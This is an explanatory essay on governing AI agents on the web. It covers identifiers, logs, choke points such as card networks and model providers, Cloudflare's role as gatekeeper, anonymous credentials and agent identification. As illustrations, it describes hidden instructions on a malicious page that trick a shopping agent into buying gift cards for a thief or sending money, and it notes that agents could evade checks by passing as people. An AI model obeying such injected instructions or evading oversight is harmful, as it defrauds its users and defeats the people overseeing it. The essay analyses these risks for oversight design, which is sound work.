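Limits and fees control how much an agent uses, but an agent can do serious harm with a single request, such as emptying a bank account, deleting a company's records or publishing a harmful package. Some researchers therefore want shared services to help oversee agents by identifying who is behind an action, stopping dangerous actions and undoing the damage where possible.

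AI companies already train their agents to follow instructions and refuse harmful tasks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that this won't be enough, because developers still can't reliably stop a malicious web page from tricking an agent, and a criminal can look for an agent that doesn't refuse. The paper draws a comparison with road safety, where driver training prevents accidents but roads also need traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which affect all drivers, however well trained. "Agent infrastructure" would play the same role for agents, through technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents themselves. Agents do harm through their dealings with other people and systems, so restricting those dealings limits the harm.

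### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Overseeing AI agents would achieve little if there were no way to identify them. Two papers from 2024, by overlapping groups of researchers, looked at how agents might be identified.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, began with who can see what an agent does. Its operator can see everything that goes into the agent and comes out of it, while an airline's booking site sees only the requests it receives. The paper proposed three measures that operators and services could share:

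- **Identifiers** on important actions, such as purchases, would show that an agent was involved and perhaps which one.
- **Real-time monitoring** would flag or block an action as it happened, without necessarily keeping a record.
- **Activity logs** would let investigators reconstruct events later.

Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap. Logs are more useful for harm that builds up slowly. If a company's hiring agent is biased, for example, the bias may be visible only across a year of decisions. Some problems appear only across many agents. Thousands of agents moving money quickly at the same time could cause a crash, even if one agent doing so would be harmless.

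Logs also create a privacy problem. If an agent reads someone's email and does their shopping, a log of its activity reveals much of that person's life. Some businesses choose AI services that promise to keep no logs. Chan and colleagues suggested collecting detailed information only where the risk justifies it.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) worked out the identifier in more detail. Each ID belongs to one "instance" of an AI system, such as a particular user's session with a chatbot, much as a tail number belongs to one aircraft and not to every Boeing 747. The ID can link to safety tests or past incidents. Web Bot Auth, by contrast, identifies only the operator. The paper recommended limited experiments. For example, a financial service could set a lower rate limit for agents without IDs but should still let them in.

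Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), notes that agents may be easier to watch than human employees in one respect, because developers can make them record their work automatically. But agents act too fast and in too many places for traditional monitoring, and a record of what an agent did may not explain why.

### Attributing, shaping and correcting what agents do

The 2025 paper covers more than visibility. It divides agent infrastructure into three functions: attributing actions to someone, shaping agents' interactions, and responding when something goes wrong.

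The main proposal for attribution is identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to the verified identity of a person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and disclose it only when the law required, as internet providers do with their subscribers' names. But stored identities can leak, and people who fear exposure may be less willing to report wrongdoing or express unpopular ideas. Chan and colleagues therefore don't recommend identity binding for every use of agents.

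An auditor could also certify facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles confidential data. As a warning, the paper cites TRUSTe, an earlier scheme that certified websites' privacy practices but often failed to carry out the checks it claimed to make. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without one.

A service could shape interactions by opening an agent channel, a separate interface or set of network addresses for agents. If malicious text began spreading from one agent to another, the service could close the channel and keep serving people. This works only if agents use the channel. A service could attract them with higher rate limits, but Chan and colleagues warned that the opportunity might not last, because agents would soon cope well with pages designed for people. Perplexity's Assistant already shops through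 Amazon's ordinary pages, so agents have less reason to use a separate channel.

Another proposal is an oversight layer that flags risky actions and lets a person or a trusted program stop them, much as a bank asks a customer to confirm an unusual payment. But people tend to ignore such warnings if they get too many.

The response function starts with incident reporting. An operator may never learn that its agent passed harmful code to another company's agent, and no operator may be watching an agent that runs on a user's own computer. Reports from affected people and agents could supply the missing information in both cases. However, agents could write thousands of convincing false reports, and a true report about an anonymous agent may give investigators no way to trace it.

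Rollbacks would cancel or reverse an agent's actions, as banks already do with some fraudulent payments. They can't reverse a physical injury, and they create a moral hazard, because users and developers who know somebody else will undo a mistake have less reason to prevent it. A shop may also struggle to plan its stock if rollbacks keep cancelling agents' orders. Chan and colleagues suggest that users could pay an insurance premium for the right to a rollback.

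Most of these measures need many companies to adopt compatible versions, and a bad standard may be hard to replace once it is widely used. For example, the internet's system for routing traffic between networks lets a network announce a route without proving that the route is genuine. In 2008 this let a Pakistani internet provider accidentally take YouTube down worldwide while trying to block it within Pakistan. Networks have still been slow to adopt a version that checks whether routes are genuine.

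### What a verified identity doesn't settle

Chan and colleagues describe agent infrastructure as a "platform for policies and norms" and accept that it doesn't determine who is liable. If a company's purchasing agent orders 10,000 chairs instead of 100, a signature wouldn't show that the company had authorised an order of that size, as with the disputed shoes. It also wouldn't settle whether the seller can insist on payment.

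Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call this the "legal attribution gap". For every act by an agent, they argue, the law must be able to establish:

1. which person or company the agent acts for;
2. whether that person had authority to do the act and delegated it properly;
3. whether they had the legal capacity to do it, which a child may lack;
4. what rights and obligations result;
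5. whether and how anyone can enforce them;
6. who is liable for any harm.

The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture starts with a public registry that links each agent to an identified person or company. The architecture puts the agent's legal terms in a form that software can check. Before each act, a component called the legal interlock compares the act with those terms, then allows it, refuses it or refers it to a responsible person. The agent also carries proof of its authority when it deals with another organisation. If the purchasing agent's terms capped orders at $5,000, the seller's system could check the cap and reject the order for 10,000 chairs.

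The uncertainty already affects business. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts, partly because they can't establish what a customer authorised. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions bind the user or company behind it.

Courts can already settle some disputes about automated systems, though. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues don't deny that courts can find answers, but they argue that courts work too slowly for agents that make thousands of decisions a day. Their argument supports keeping good records more than it supports having software apply the law, since lawyers often disagree about what a contract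 means. Blycha and colleagues also concede that badly drafted terms could do more harm than they prevent.

The proposal is also untested. Its authors are running simulations but have not yet published the results. They expect the benefit to depend on how many participants register. They advise organisations to deal only with registered agents, which is much stricter than the lower rate limit that *IDs for AI Systems* suggested for agents without IDs.

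### How payment companies and registrars became enforcers

Governments controlled conduct through third parties long before AI agents existed. A pharmacist who refuses to supply a drug without a prescription is one example. In 1986 the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman called such third parties "gatekeepers" because they can prevent wrongdoing by withholding their cooperation.

*Chokepoints* (Tusikov, 2016) examines how large internet companies came to do this for trademark owners. Tusikov interviewed 90 officials, company representatives and campaigners in four countries, according to a review by Bannerman (2019). She treats the start of a new phase as the earlier campaign against WikiLeaks, which lost payment and domain services after pressure on its suppliers. In 2012, protests stopped a US bill, the Stop Online Piracy Act, that would have made it easier to cut off websites accused of infringement.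 Tusikov found eight informal agreements that introduced much the same measures without a law.

The method was fast because it relied on contracts. A brand owner who found a website selling fake handbags could send PayPal a complaint, evidence and proof of the trademark. If PayPal agreed that the site had broken its terms of use, it emailed the seller and closed the account. Nobody had to find the seller, work out which country's law applied or wait for a court order. Losing an account hurt sellers badly because Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had such a large share of the market that they were hard to replace, according to *Revenue Chokepoints*, a chapter of the book.

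Contracts can bind domain name holders anywhere in the world, as Post describes in *Internet Infrastructure and IP Censorship*. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, can't make laws, but it accredits the registrars that sell the names, and registrars may sell only to customers who accept ICANN's trademark dispute policy. The policy gives the holder a chance to respond before a panel decides, so enforcement through a choke point doesn't have to be secret or one-sided.

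The payment agreements had much weaker protections. The companies could change their terms quickly and often investigated complaints out of public view. PayPal threatened to drop providers of virtual private networks, which have many lawful uses, because some customers used them to reach pirated films. Tusikov, in *Corporate Gatekeepers on the Internet*, calls this a "sledgehammer approach". Online marketplaces also removed lawful products because they did not know enough to tell every fake from a lawful product. EFF has criticised such deals as "shadow regulation" and wants the people affected to have a say in the rules.

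Bannerman reports that British payment processors were reluctant to cooperate until the City of London Police threatened to charge them with money laundering.

### Six conditions for a useful choke point

A choke point for agents is a service whose rules bind most of them because they have to use it. Tusikov's cases and the proposals for agents suggest that such a service must meet six conditions to oversee agents effectively.

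| Condition | What it means | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Most of the agents that could do the harm use the service | ICANN's policy works widely because its contracts reach domain holders everywhere |
| Sight | The service receives enough information to tell harmful conduct from harmless conduct | Marketplaces removed lawful goods because they couldn't always recognise fakes |
| Authority | A law or contract allows it to refuse, limit or report the conduct | PayPal could close accounts under its terms of use |
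| Reason | It gains by acting or loses by doing nothing | British payment processors acted only under threat of prosecution |
| Timing | It can act before the harm happens, or while someone can still reverse it | A rollback is useless after an irreversible action |
| Resistance to bypass | An agent that it refuses can't easily get the same result another way | Sellers found it hard to replace the main payment companies |

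Coverage, meaning how many agents use a service today, is easy to confuse with resistance to bypass, which depends on what agents can do once the service starts refusing them. An agent channel with high rate limits might attract nearly every agent, then lose the harmful ones on the day it starts checking them.

Intervening in time is especially difficult with agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not work when agents act at superhuman speed or take irreversible actions. Having a person check every action would help, but it would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

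### When a payment network refuses a purchase

Suppose a user gives an agent a credit card and asks it to buy running shoes for about $90. Hidden instructions on a malicious page lead the agent to try to buy $900 of gift cards for a thief instead. The shop sends the payment request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. The bank usually decides whether to approve it, following the network's rules and often using the network's fraud checks.

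**Coverage** is good for purchases, because so many shops take cards. It is poor for agents' activity overall, since most of it, such as reading pages, writing code and downloading packages, involves no payment. A card network could help oversee agents' spending but would not detect an agent deleting a company's records.

The network also has limited information. It normally receives the card details, shop, amount and time, so it may detect that spending $900 at a gift card shop is unusual for this customer. It doesn't receive the user's request for shoes or the page that tricked the agent. If the agent had bought $90 of gift cards, the payment might have looked normal. Programmes such as Mastercard's Agent Pay could tell the network that an agent is involved, and proof of what the user had asked for would help even more.

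The network and the bank clearly have **authority** to stop the payment without a court order, because their contracts with each other, the shop and the cardholder allow it. But they can't shut down the agent, stop it from trying something else or inspect its operator's logs.

Banks' and card networks' incentive to act depends largely on who would bear the loss. Banks have spent heavily on fraud checks because they often have to refund customers. In this case the customer gave the agent the card, so it may be unclear whether the purchase was unauthorised. Blycha and colleagues cite a payments industry group that found no agreed standard in the Asia-Pacific region for who is liable when an agent exceeds its instructions. If the customer had to pay, the bank would have less to gain from refusing the purchase. The network also earns fees on approved purchases, so it has some reason not to refuse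 too many.

The network's great strength is that it can block a purchase before it goes through. The bank answers within seconds, before the shop releases the gift cards, so if it declines, nobody has to get the money back. This helps less against a fraud made up of hundreds of small purchases on different cards, because the pattern may appear only after most of them have gone through.

**Resistance to bypass** is weaker than Tusikov's cases might suggest. Those cases involved sellers, who lose most of their customers if they can't take the main cards. The agent is a buyer and needs only one payment method that the shop accepts. If its card is refused, it could try a second card, a bank transfer, or stablecoins where the shop takes them. The refusal would still stop the purchase if the user had given the agent just one card and no other access to money.

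A card network is therefore a promising place to stop certain purchases but a poor place to oversee agents as a whole. Even for purchases, its usefulness depends on liability rules and on how many ways to pay the user has given the agent.

### Model providers as a choke point

Companies that supply AI models through APIs could also oversee agents. Many agents send a model the user's goal and the latest web page before each step, much as Perplexity's Assistant sends them to Perplexity's servers. The model's provider handles each of these exchanges, whether the agent is buying shoes or deleting files.

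A provider can therefore see much of what the card network can't. In the gift card case, the provider would receive both the request for shoes and the page with the hidden instructions. It could stop the agent before the order reached the shop, and its terms of use would normally let it suspend the account. But it may not learn what happened after the agent acted, and a user can hide the purpose of a task by splitting the task among several providers.

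*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models after training. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already used the underlying technology commercially, though that doesn't mean the technology is good enough for oversight. Ansari found that the measures depend on a cooperative company running the model and on users having limited skills, and that none would be adequate against a highly capable state.

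The main weakness of this approach is that people can bypass the shared services. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make it work, and run it without a provider. They can also retrain it to remove its built-in restrictions. In 2024, Chan and colleagues expected providers to see a substantial share of agent activity because the most capable models were available only through them. That may still hold for the hardest tasks, but an agent running on a less capable model can also misuse a credit card.

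Agents that run outside the providers' APIs still have to deal with shops, banks and registries. Chan and colleagues proposed that these services could act as "distributed enforcement mechanisms" by requiring identifiers, and that cloud companies could question customers who run agents at large scale. They also recognized that an agent could avoid checks on agents by behaving like a person.

Providers have reasons both to intervene and not to. Anthropic has told investors that it may face claims for harm its agents cause, even when a customer set them up or supervised them. But providers also earn money from use, and many business customers pay for privacy. Some providers, including OpenAI, run their own agents, so they would be overseeing their own products. Blycha and colleagues object to letting AI companies own or operate the legal infrastructure for agents, on the principle that nobody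 should judge their own case.

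## The case against a few companies deciding which agents get in

Companies that decide which agents may enter websites can end up making decisions in which they have a stake. Most critics of these companies don't object to signed requests. Agent Community, whose essay accuses Cloudflare of gatekeeping, calls signatures the right long-term way to make automated traffic accountable. But a signature only shows who sent a request. A site also needs a list of senders it trusts, and if thousands of sites rely on one company's list, that company largely decides which agents get in.

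### How much of the web one list covers

Hogg and Hwang (2025), in *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, give Cloudflare over 82% of the world market for software that protects sites from bots and floods of traffic. They put its share of all websites at about 20%, so their claim that more than 82% of the web uses Cloudflare to detect bots can't be right. The higher figure covers only sites that buy this kind of protection. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, put Cloudflare's share of the most-visited sites at 36%.

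An agent often visits several sites for one task, so a block covering a fifth of websites can affect much more than a fifth of its tasks. Suppose an agent compares ten shops, each with a 20% chance of using Cloudflare. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the chance for each shop is 36%, it is 99%. An agent that Cloudflare blocked could still reach most of the shops, but nearly all its comparisons would be less complete than those of a rival that Cloudflare let through.

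### What it takes to get on the list

Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, so that the company could find the bot in a sample of its traffic. Agent Community complained about this minimum in August 2025, and it did favour established operators. A new agent that opened 20 pages for each task would have needed over 50 tasks a day to qualify.

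This part of the complaint seems out of date. Cloudflare's current rules, in *Verified bots*, list no minimum. A bot has to identify itself honestly and behave well, and its operator can publish a list of network addresses instead of signing requests.

Operators have to apply to Cloudflare to have their bots verified. The dashboard shows whether a bot has been rejected but not why, so operators have to ask customer support for the reason. The rules don't describe an appeal process. A bot can lose its verified status because of an unpatched security flaw or traffic that doesn't match its stated purpose, and after repeated violations Cloudflare may withdraw that status from all of an organisation's bots. These rules are a sensible way to protect customers, but the same company writes them, applies them and handles complaints about them.

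The rules also favor one side in the dispute over whether an agent is its user's tool. Verified agents must obey robots.txt, which browsers ignore. An operator that regards its agent as a kind of browser may want to ignore the file too, but then it can't get on the list, even if the courts uphold its right to visit.

Agent Community also objected that Cloudflare had fitted agents into a programme designed for crawlers. Cloudflare moved further in that direction in July 2026, when it merged its category for signed agents into the one for verified bots. It now labels services with many users "intermediaries".

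Large operators may also have more influence over the rules. In September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduced an "Accountable" designation for crawlers that serve both search and AI, as part of a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Smaller search companies may be able to qualify too, but they probably had less say in the conditions.

### Whether sites can go around the list

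Cloudflare calls itself "one option, not the whole stack" and says anyone can implement the standards it uses, which is true of the technology. According to Noqta, a software vendor, Cloudflare has published free code for checking signatures, including a plugin for an ordinary web server. PPC Land, a marketing news site, names Vercel, Shopify and Visa among the companies that have implemented the protocol. Shopify also gives signed bots higher limits even if they have not enrolled with Cloudflare.

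These alternatives are most useful to people with technical skill. A site owner who installs the free code must still decide which domains to trust. If the site is behind Cloudflare, the owner's checks can't let in an agent that Cloudflare has already blocked, so the owner has to change Cloudflare's settings.

Many owners never change a default. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that the September block on agents applies to all new domains. Free accounts would also switch unless their owners opted out before September 15, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*. Cloudflare used to exempt verified bots from its default blocking, but customers' AI settings now apply to them too.

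Cloudflare's default blocks ChatGPT's agent as well as a student's, so it doesn't favour large operators. But it lets one company change, in a single day, which agents a great many sites admit. Cloudflare could support its claim that site owners are in control by publishing how many of them change the setting.

### When the gatekeeper also sells agents

Cloudflare filters agents for websites and also sells services to the people who build agents. In August 2026 it launched a platform for running agents, a browser for agents called Kitesurf, and digital wallets that agents can pay from (Jones, Samborski and Liao, *Everything we launched during Agents Week*). It also collects payments from bots on behalf of site owners. Browserbase, which rents out cloud browsers, therefore competes with Cloudflare while needing its approval.

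Cloudflare describes itself as neutral and says its own products have "no privileged path". Some evidence supports this. Lee reported that Cloudflare's cloud browser entered the signed-agent category at the same time as Browserbase and Anchor Browser, two direct competitors. Cloudflare also gives its own browser a bot score of 1, which marks a client as certainly automated, so customers who block clients with that score also block Cloudflare's browser.

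Hogg and Hwang ask whether Cloudflare would block a new crawler that competed with one of its partners, but they don't name a case where this happened. Some critics also have a stake in the outcome. Bright Data, whose *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many* accuses Cloudflare of trying to become a toll booth, sells data collected from websites. Cloudflare does have a conflict of interest, but there is little evidence that it has abused its position. Outsiders would find abuse hard to detect, though, because they can't compare the reasons Cloudflare gives to rivals and to partners.

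Amazon's conflict is more direct, because it owns the shop that agents are trying to use. It has tried to keep out Perplexity's agent and Meta's Muse while promoting Rufus, its own shopping assistant. In 2025 it began testing Buy for Me, an agent that buys from other companies' websites for people using Amazon's app. The rule Amazon's spokesperson set for outside agents would require Buy for Me to identify itself and leave any shop that asks it to.

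Amazon's security concerns may be genuine even if the exclusions also help its own products. One test is how Amazon treats an agent that identifies itself and never stores a customer's password. If Amazon refused that agent too, security would explain less of its policy.

### What competition law could do

American courts generally let a company choose whom it deals with, even if it has a monopoly, with narrow exceptions. Besides showing that Amazon had shut them out, Perplexity or Meta would have to show that it had monopoly power in a particular market and had used the exclusion to keep or extend that power.

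European law may offer them more. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that a dominant company that has opened a platform to other developers can break the law by refusing access, even if rivals could survive without the platform. An agent's operator could cite this ruling if Amazon admitted some outside agents and refused others. Amazon could reply that it built its web pages for shoppers, not for other companies' software.

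A case against Cloudflare would be harder, because it blocks agents on behalf of site owners, who are usually free to refuse them. A regulator would probably have to show that Cloudflare used its list to harm competitors in another business, such as cloud browsers. The outcome would depend heavily on how the regulator defined the market, since Cloudflare protects a fifth of all websites but most of those that use a service like its own.

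Cloudflare has asked Britain's Competition and Markets Authority to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. Weiss and colleagues write that Google supplies about 88% of sites' referral visits, so few sites can risk blocking its combined crawler. Critics make much the same argument about Cloudflare, that a company with this much influence over access shouldn't set the terms alone.

### Open lists and a right to reasons

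In October 2025, Cloudflare proposed a common format for lists of agents as one remedy. Each list contains the web addresses where sites can find agents' public keys. Anyone can publish a list and any site can import it, so a university could vouch for research crawlers and a consumer group for shopping agents. Site owners could then use Cloudflare for protection without relying on its judgement of agents. But they would still have to pick a list, and most would probably keep the one their provider chose.

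Agent Community wants a neutral directory and a standard set of error codes. A refused operator could then tell whether its signature had failed or the site had chosen not to admit it. The codes would have helped the small crawler operator who couldn't tell why Shopify had refused its signed requests.

Hogg and Hwang would rather extend robots.txt through the IETF, so that any site could state which uses of its pages it allows. Every site could then set rules in the same way, but sites would still need someone to block crawlers that ignore those rules.

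None of these measures gives a rejected operator a hearing. A process like ICANN's for disputed domain names could provide one. It would cost money, and an abusive operator could use it to delay removal unless the company could suspend the agent in the meantime.

### Reading without giving a name

People can read much of the web without saying who they are. Those who use a popular agent can still do so under Web Bot Auth, the signing standard, because thousands of users share the operator's key. But a person who runs an agent from their own domain is both operator and user, so sites could compare records and track that person from one site to another.

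Identification requirements may also extend beyond an agent's operator to its user. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the user behind a shared agent, in a header that proxies have long used to report a client's network address.

*Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), by other people at Cloudflare, argues that an assistant booking concert tickets needs anonymity as much as a person does. It says a system can have only two of three properties, "decentralized, anonymous, accountable". The web is mostly decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked client can return under a new identity. Logins make clients accountable but end anonymity, and Cloudflare expects more sites to require an account just to read a page if nobody finds an alternative.

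Browser makers have argued over one alternative, device attestation, in which a phone or computer proves to a site that it runs approved software. Mozilla (2026) objects that this gives hardware manufacturers control over access to the web. Google abandoned an attestation plan, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023. Mozilla says the plan could have made building a new browser "virtually impossible", because sites could have admitted only the browsers on an approved list.

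### How an anonymous credential works

Mozilla argues that to prevent most abuse by bots, a site only needs proof that each visitor is within a reasonable limit. An anonymous credential can provide that proof without revealing who the visitor is.

One way to make such a credential is a blind signature, in which an issuer signs a token without seeing it. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but small ones show the method:

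1. The issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the 7th power, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder.
2. The user's browser picks 19 as its token and 2 as a disguise. It multiplies 19 by 2³ to get 152, divides by 33 and sends the issuer the remainder, 20.
3. The issuer checks that the user has an account in good standing and signs 20. The result is 26.
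4. The browser divides 26 by its disguise, 2. This leaves 13, a valid signature for 19.
5. Later, the browser shows a site 19 and 13. The site works out 13³, which is 2,197, and divides by 33. The remainder is 19, so the signature is genuine.

The issuer saw 20 and 26, while the site receives 19 and 13. Even if they compare records, they can't link the two pairs, because other tokens with other disguises would also have produced 20.

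Cloudflare already handles billions of tokens a day under Privacy Pass, a standard that uses this method among others. But a site can't easily cancel tokens that a client already holds, and it may learn which company issued them, which reveals something about the user.

In June 2026, Cloudflare, Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which are meant to solve both problems. Suppose a subscriber to a VPN service wants to read a news site:

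1. The VPN company gives the subscriber's browser an endorsement. In this role it is called an anchor.
2. The news site asks for a credential. The browser proves that it has an endorsement from one of the anchors the site trusts, without revealing which one, and receives a credential with a hidden counter.
3. On later visits, the browser proves that the counter is above the level the site requires. The site learns only yes or no.
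4. The site can raise or lower the counter without seeing its value, or end access by refusing to renew the credential.

An agent can carry its user's credential, so the user loses access if the agent misbehaves. The agent's operator could also act as an anchor and vouch for its own agents.

*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), an early technical draft with the same design, shows how much abuse remains possible. A client that can make *X* requests before it loses a credential and has *E* endorsements can make *X* × *E* requests in total. With a limit of 100 requests, three endorsements allow 300 requests and 10,000 allow a million. The limit therefore works only if anchors vouch for people on the basis of something hard to get in bulk, such as a paid subscription.

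Hiding the anchor also prevents the site from giving a larger starting allowance to people with a strong endorsement, since that would reveal which kind they had. Mozilla expects sites to set the allowance to suit the weakest anchor they accept. If a site accepts only one anchor, everyone with a credential must have used it, so the anchor isn't hidden.

### Who gets to vouch

rud.is (2026), a blog whose author has worked on measuring the internet, accepts most of the cryptography but objects that nobody has settled who may issue tokens. Companies with many account holders are the obvious candidates, and several of them are behind PACT. People could also sell their tokens. The natural defence would be to tie tokens to approved hardware, which would bring back device attestation.

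The main concern raised in the blog is a "ratchet", in which tokens start as a convenience and gradually become a requirement. Suppose a site has 900 honest visitors and 100 abusive bots, and no bot has a token. If 10% of the honest visitors have tokens, 810 of the 910 visitors without one (89%) are honest. If 95% have tokens, only 45 of the 145 without one (31%) are honest. The site then has good reason to block everyone without a token, though it never planned to require one. That could shut out web archives, security researchers and people with unusual browsers.

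Cloudflare conceded the danger two months before the announcement, writing that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties". Its proposed test was that anyone should be able to build their own device and browser and still reach the web. The PACT design includes some measures meant to meet that test. Sites can choose which anchors to trust, and a visitor without an endorsement can still solve a CAPTCHA or log in.

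PACT could still concentrate power in a new place, the outside companies that sites can use to check credentials. Schlesinger and colleagues acknowledge that these companies benefit from scale, because one that serves more sites sees more of how clients behave. A few of them could end up deciding access for much of the web, even with hundreds of anchors to choose from.

rud.is asks for many independent issuers, an appeals process for anyone refused a token and an exemption for research and archiving. It also wants a promise that sites will never penalise clients without tokens. This promise would be the hardest to keep, because every site sets its own rules, and one overrun by bots would have to go on serving them to honour it.

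## Can a service tell an agent from a person, and whom it acts for?

Lists, tokens and signatures help a service only with agents whose operators use them. To treat any other agent differently from a person, it has to recognise the agent in another way. Even then, it may not know who sent the agent or what that person allowed it to do.

### How many agents sign their requests

Meta's Muse agent did not identify itself when Amazon blocked it in September 2026. A few weeks later, it began identifying itself on only some of its requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, had seen signatures on requests from Muse and one of Meta's crawlers since about October 12.

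Segura wrote on October 30 that Meta was signing more requests over time but that the number was still "relatively small", without giving a count or percentage. He said that sites still need other ways to detect agents, which DataDome sells. Meta had not announced the signing, and its public page on recognising its crawlers mentioned only network addresses.

His account is plausible, since Google also signs only some of its agent's requests. With partial signing, a shop that required a signature from Muse would turn away most of Muse's visits, but accepting unsigned requests that claim to come from Muse might let in impostors.

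The signed share of all agent traffic is much harder to measure because, although signed requests are easy to count, the total has to include agents that nobody recognised. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) counted 7.9 billion requests from AI agents early in the year, across a network that serves more than 400 large organisations. However, that total includes many programs that crawl and index sites, because the report defines "AI agent" broadly. It also leaves out agents that passed for people, so it can't be used to calculate the signed share accurately.

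### What operators disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. For most of the agents, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI.

This method measures what developers document, not how their agents behave. An agent may identify itself to websites even if its developer never documented this, or it may not behave as documented. The index also describes the agents of 2025, before Muse and OpenAI's dots brought personal agents to many more people.

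In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and recorded for 40 days the responses of 130 bots that identified themselves. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

The study covers one institution and mostly concerns crawlers, so it doesn't show how often shopping agents obey robots.txt. Bots that identify themselves probably also obey it more often than those that don't. Still, a site can't use the file to tell agents from people, because browsers ignore it too.

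### Why a local agent looks like its user

A shop recognises a signed-in customer by the cookie the browser sends with each request. If the customer asks an agent in the same browser to reorder socks, the browser sends the same cookie with the agent's requests.

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for the heads of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) describes other ways that local agents work. Some use functions inside mobile apps, and others use permissions that the phone's or computer's operating system already has. In all these cases, the service may receive the same account identity, device signals and app traffic as it would from the customer. Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, but not as proof that a person performed the action.

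A site can look for signs of automation in a visitor's behavior, but the results are hard to act on while agents are rare. Suppose 10,000 customers sign in to a shop one day, and agents control 200 of those sessions. A detector that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people would flag 180 agents and 196 people, so a shop that blocked everyone flagged would block more people than agents.

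Even a perfect detector would show only that software was clicking, not whether the customer or a thief had told it to cancel a contract.

### Agents that sites block by accident

Sites also turn away agents they want. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, describes how the agents Muse and dots ran into tests meant to stop bots, such as prompts to prove they were human. They met these tests even on the sites of partners such as Walmart, which was helping Meta develop a standard for agents at the time.

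Anti-abuse filters can mistake agents for abusers because they have long treated automation as a sign of abuse. According to slides about reCAPTCHA, Google's human-verification service, for a meeting of the IETF's Web Bot Auth group, anti-abuse systems put much of their effort into detecting automation because abusers rely on it heavily. Agents are automated too, so they are "guilty by association". The slides acknowledge that users, agents and sites all want the agent to succeed, and that "anti-abuse operators are in the way right now".

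Other companies have blocked agents on purpose. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, summarises an October report by The Verge that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab, citing security, keep agents out of customers' accounts. Delta stops agents from booking tickets, and Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data. Users also reported new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak.

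When a website blocks an AI agent, the user often can't tell whether the block was deliberate. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, lists security rules, mistaken identification as a scraper and manual blocks among the causes, all of which may look to the user like the same failed task. A count of failed tasks therefore wouldn't show how many companies object to agents.

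Signed requests could prevent many of the accidents if the site's filter checks signatures and the owner has chosen to admit the agent. At Delta, they would only make an agent easier to recognise and refuse.

### Operator, user, permission and running agent

Even after a bank recognises an agent, it may want proof of four separate facts before showing the agent an account or moving any money.

| Fact | Question | Possible proof | What the proof leaves open |
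|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Which company runs the agent? | A Web Bot Auth signature | Which of the operator's users sent it |
| User | Whose account is it acting for? | The customer signs in on the bank's page | Whether the customer asked for this payment |
| Permission | What did the customer allow? | A token that lets the agent view the account but not make payments | Whether the agent understood its task |
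| Running agent | Which session of the agent sent the request? | An ID for each session, as *IDs for AI Systems* proposed | Whether anyone authorised the session |

A separate ID for each session matters when a bank customer uses the same agent for two tasks at once. The agent might be checking a balance in one session while a malicious page has tricked it into sending money to a thief in the other. The operator and the user are the same in both, and the permission may be too. Without session IDs, the bank would have to stop both sessions or neither.

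Even proof of the operator may not show which company an agent belongs to. Under the signed-agent rules that Lee described, a signature may identify only the remote browser platform the agent runs on, such as Browserbase.

Cloudflare's Hashed User ID identifies individual accounts behind a shared agent, which offers partial proof of who the user is. A hash is a string calculated from other data, such as an account number. The same data always gives the same string, but it is hard to recover the data from the string. A site can therefore block one abusive account without knowing the person's name.

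Someone who loses access could open another account with the same operator, so the ID's value as a defence depends on how hard the operator makes that. The ID also doesn't show what the user asked the agent to do. Cloudflare's position paper on agents includes a four-level scale of user identity, so the company doesn't expect every site to need the same amount of information about a user.

Rijo notes that the paper deals with local agents separately, near the end. Trusted Agent Delegation, the coalition Cloudflare announced in the paper, may therefore do little at first for a shop that can't tell a customer from an agent in the customer's browser.

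### Lending an agent part of an account

Most proposals for proving permission build on OAuth, a standard that many people have used without knowing its name. When a calendar app asks to read someone's Google Calendar, OAuth lets that person agree without giving the app a password:

1. The app sends the person to Google's own sign-in page.
2. Google shows what the app wants to do, such as read events but not change them.
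3. If the person agrees, Google gives the app a token, a string of characters that stands for this permission.
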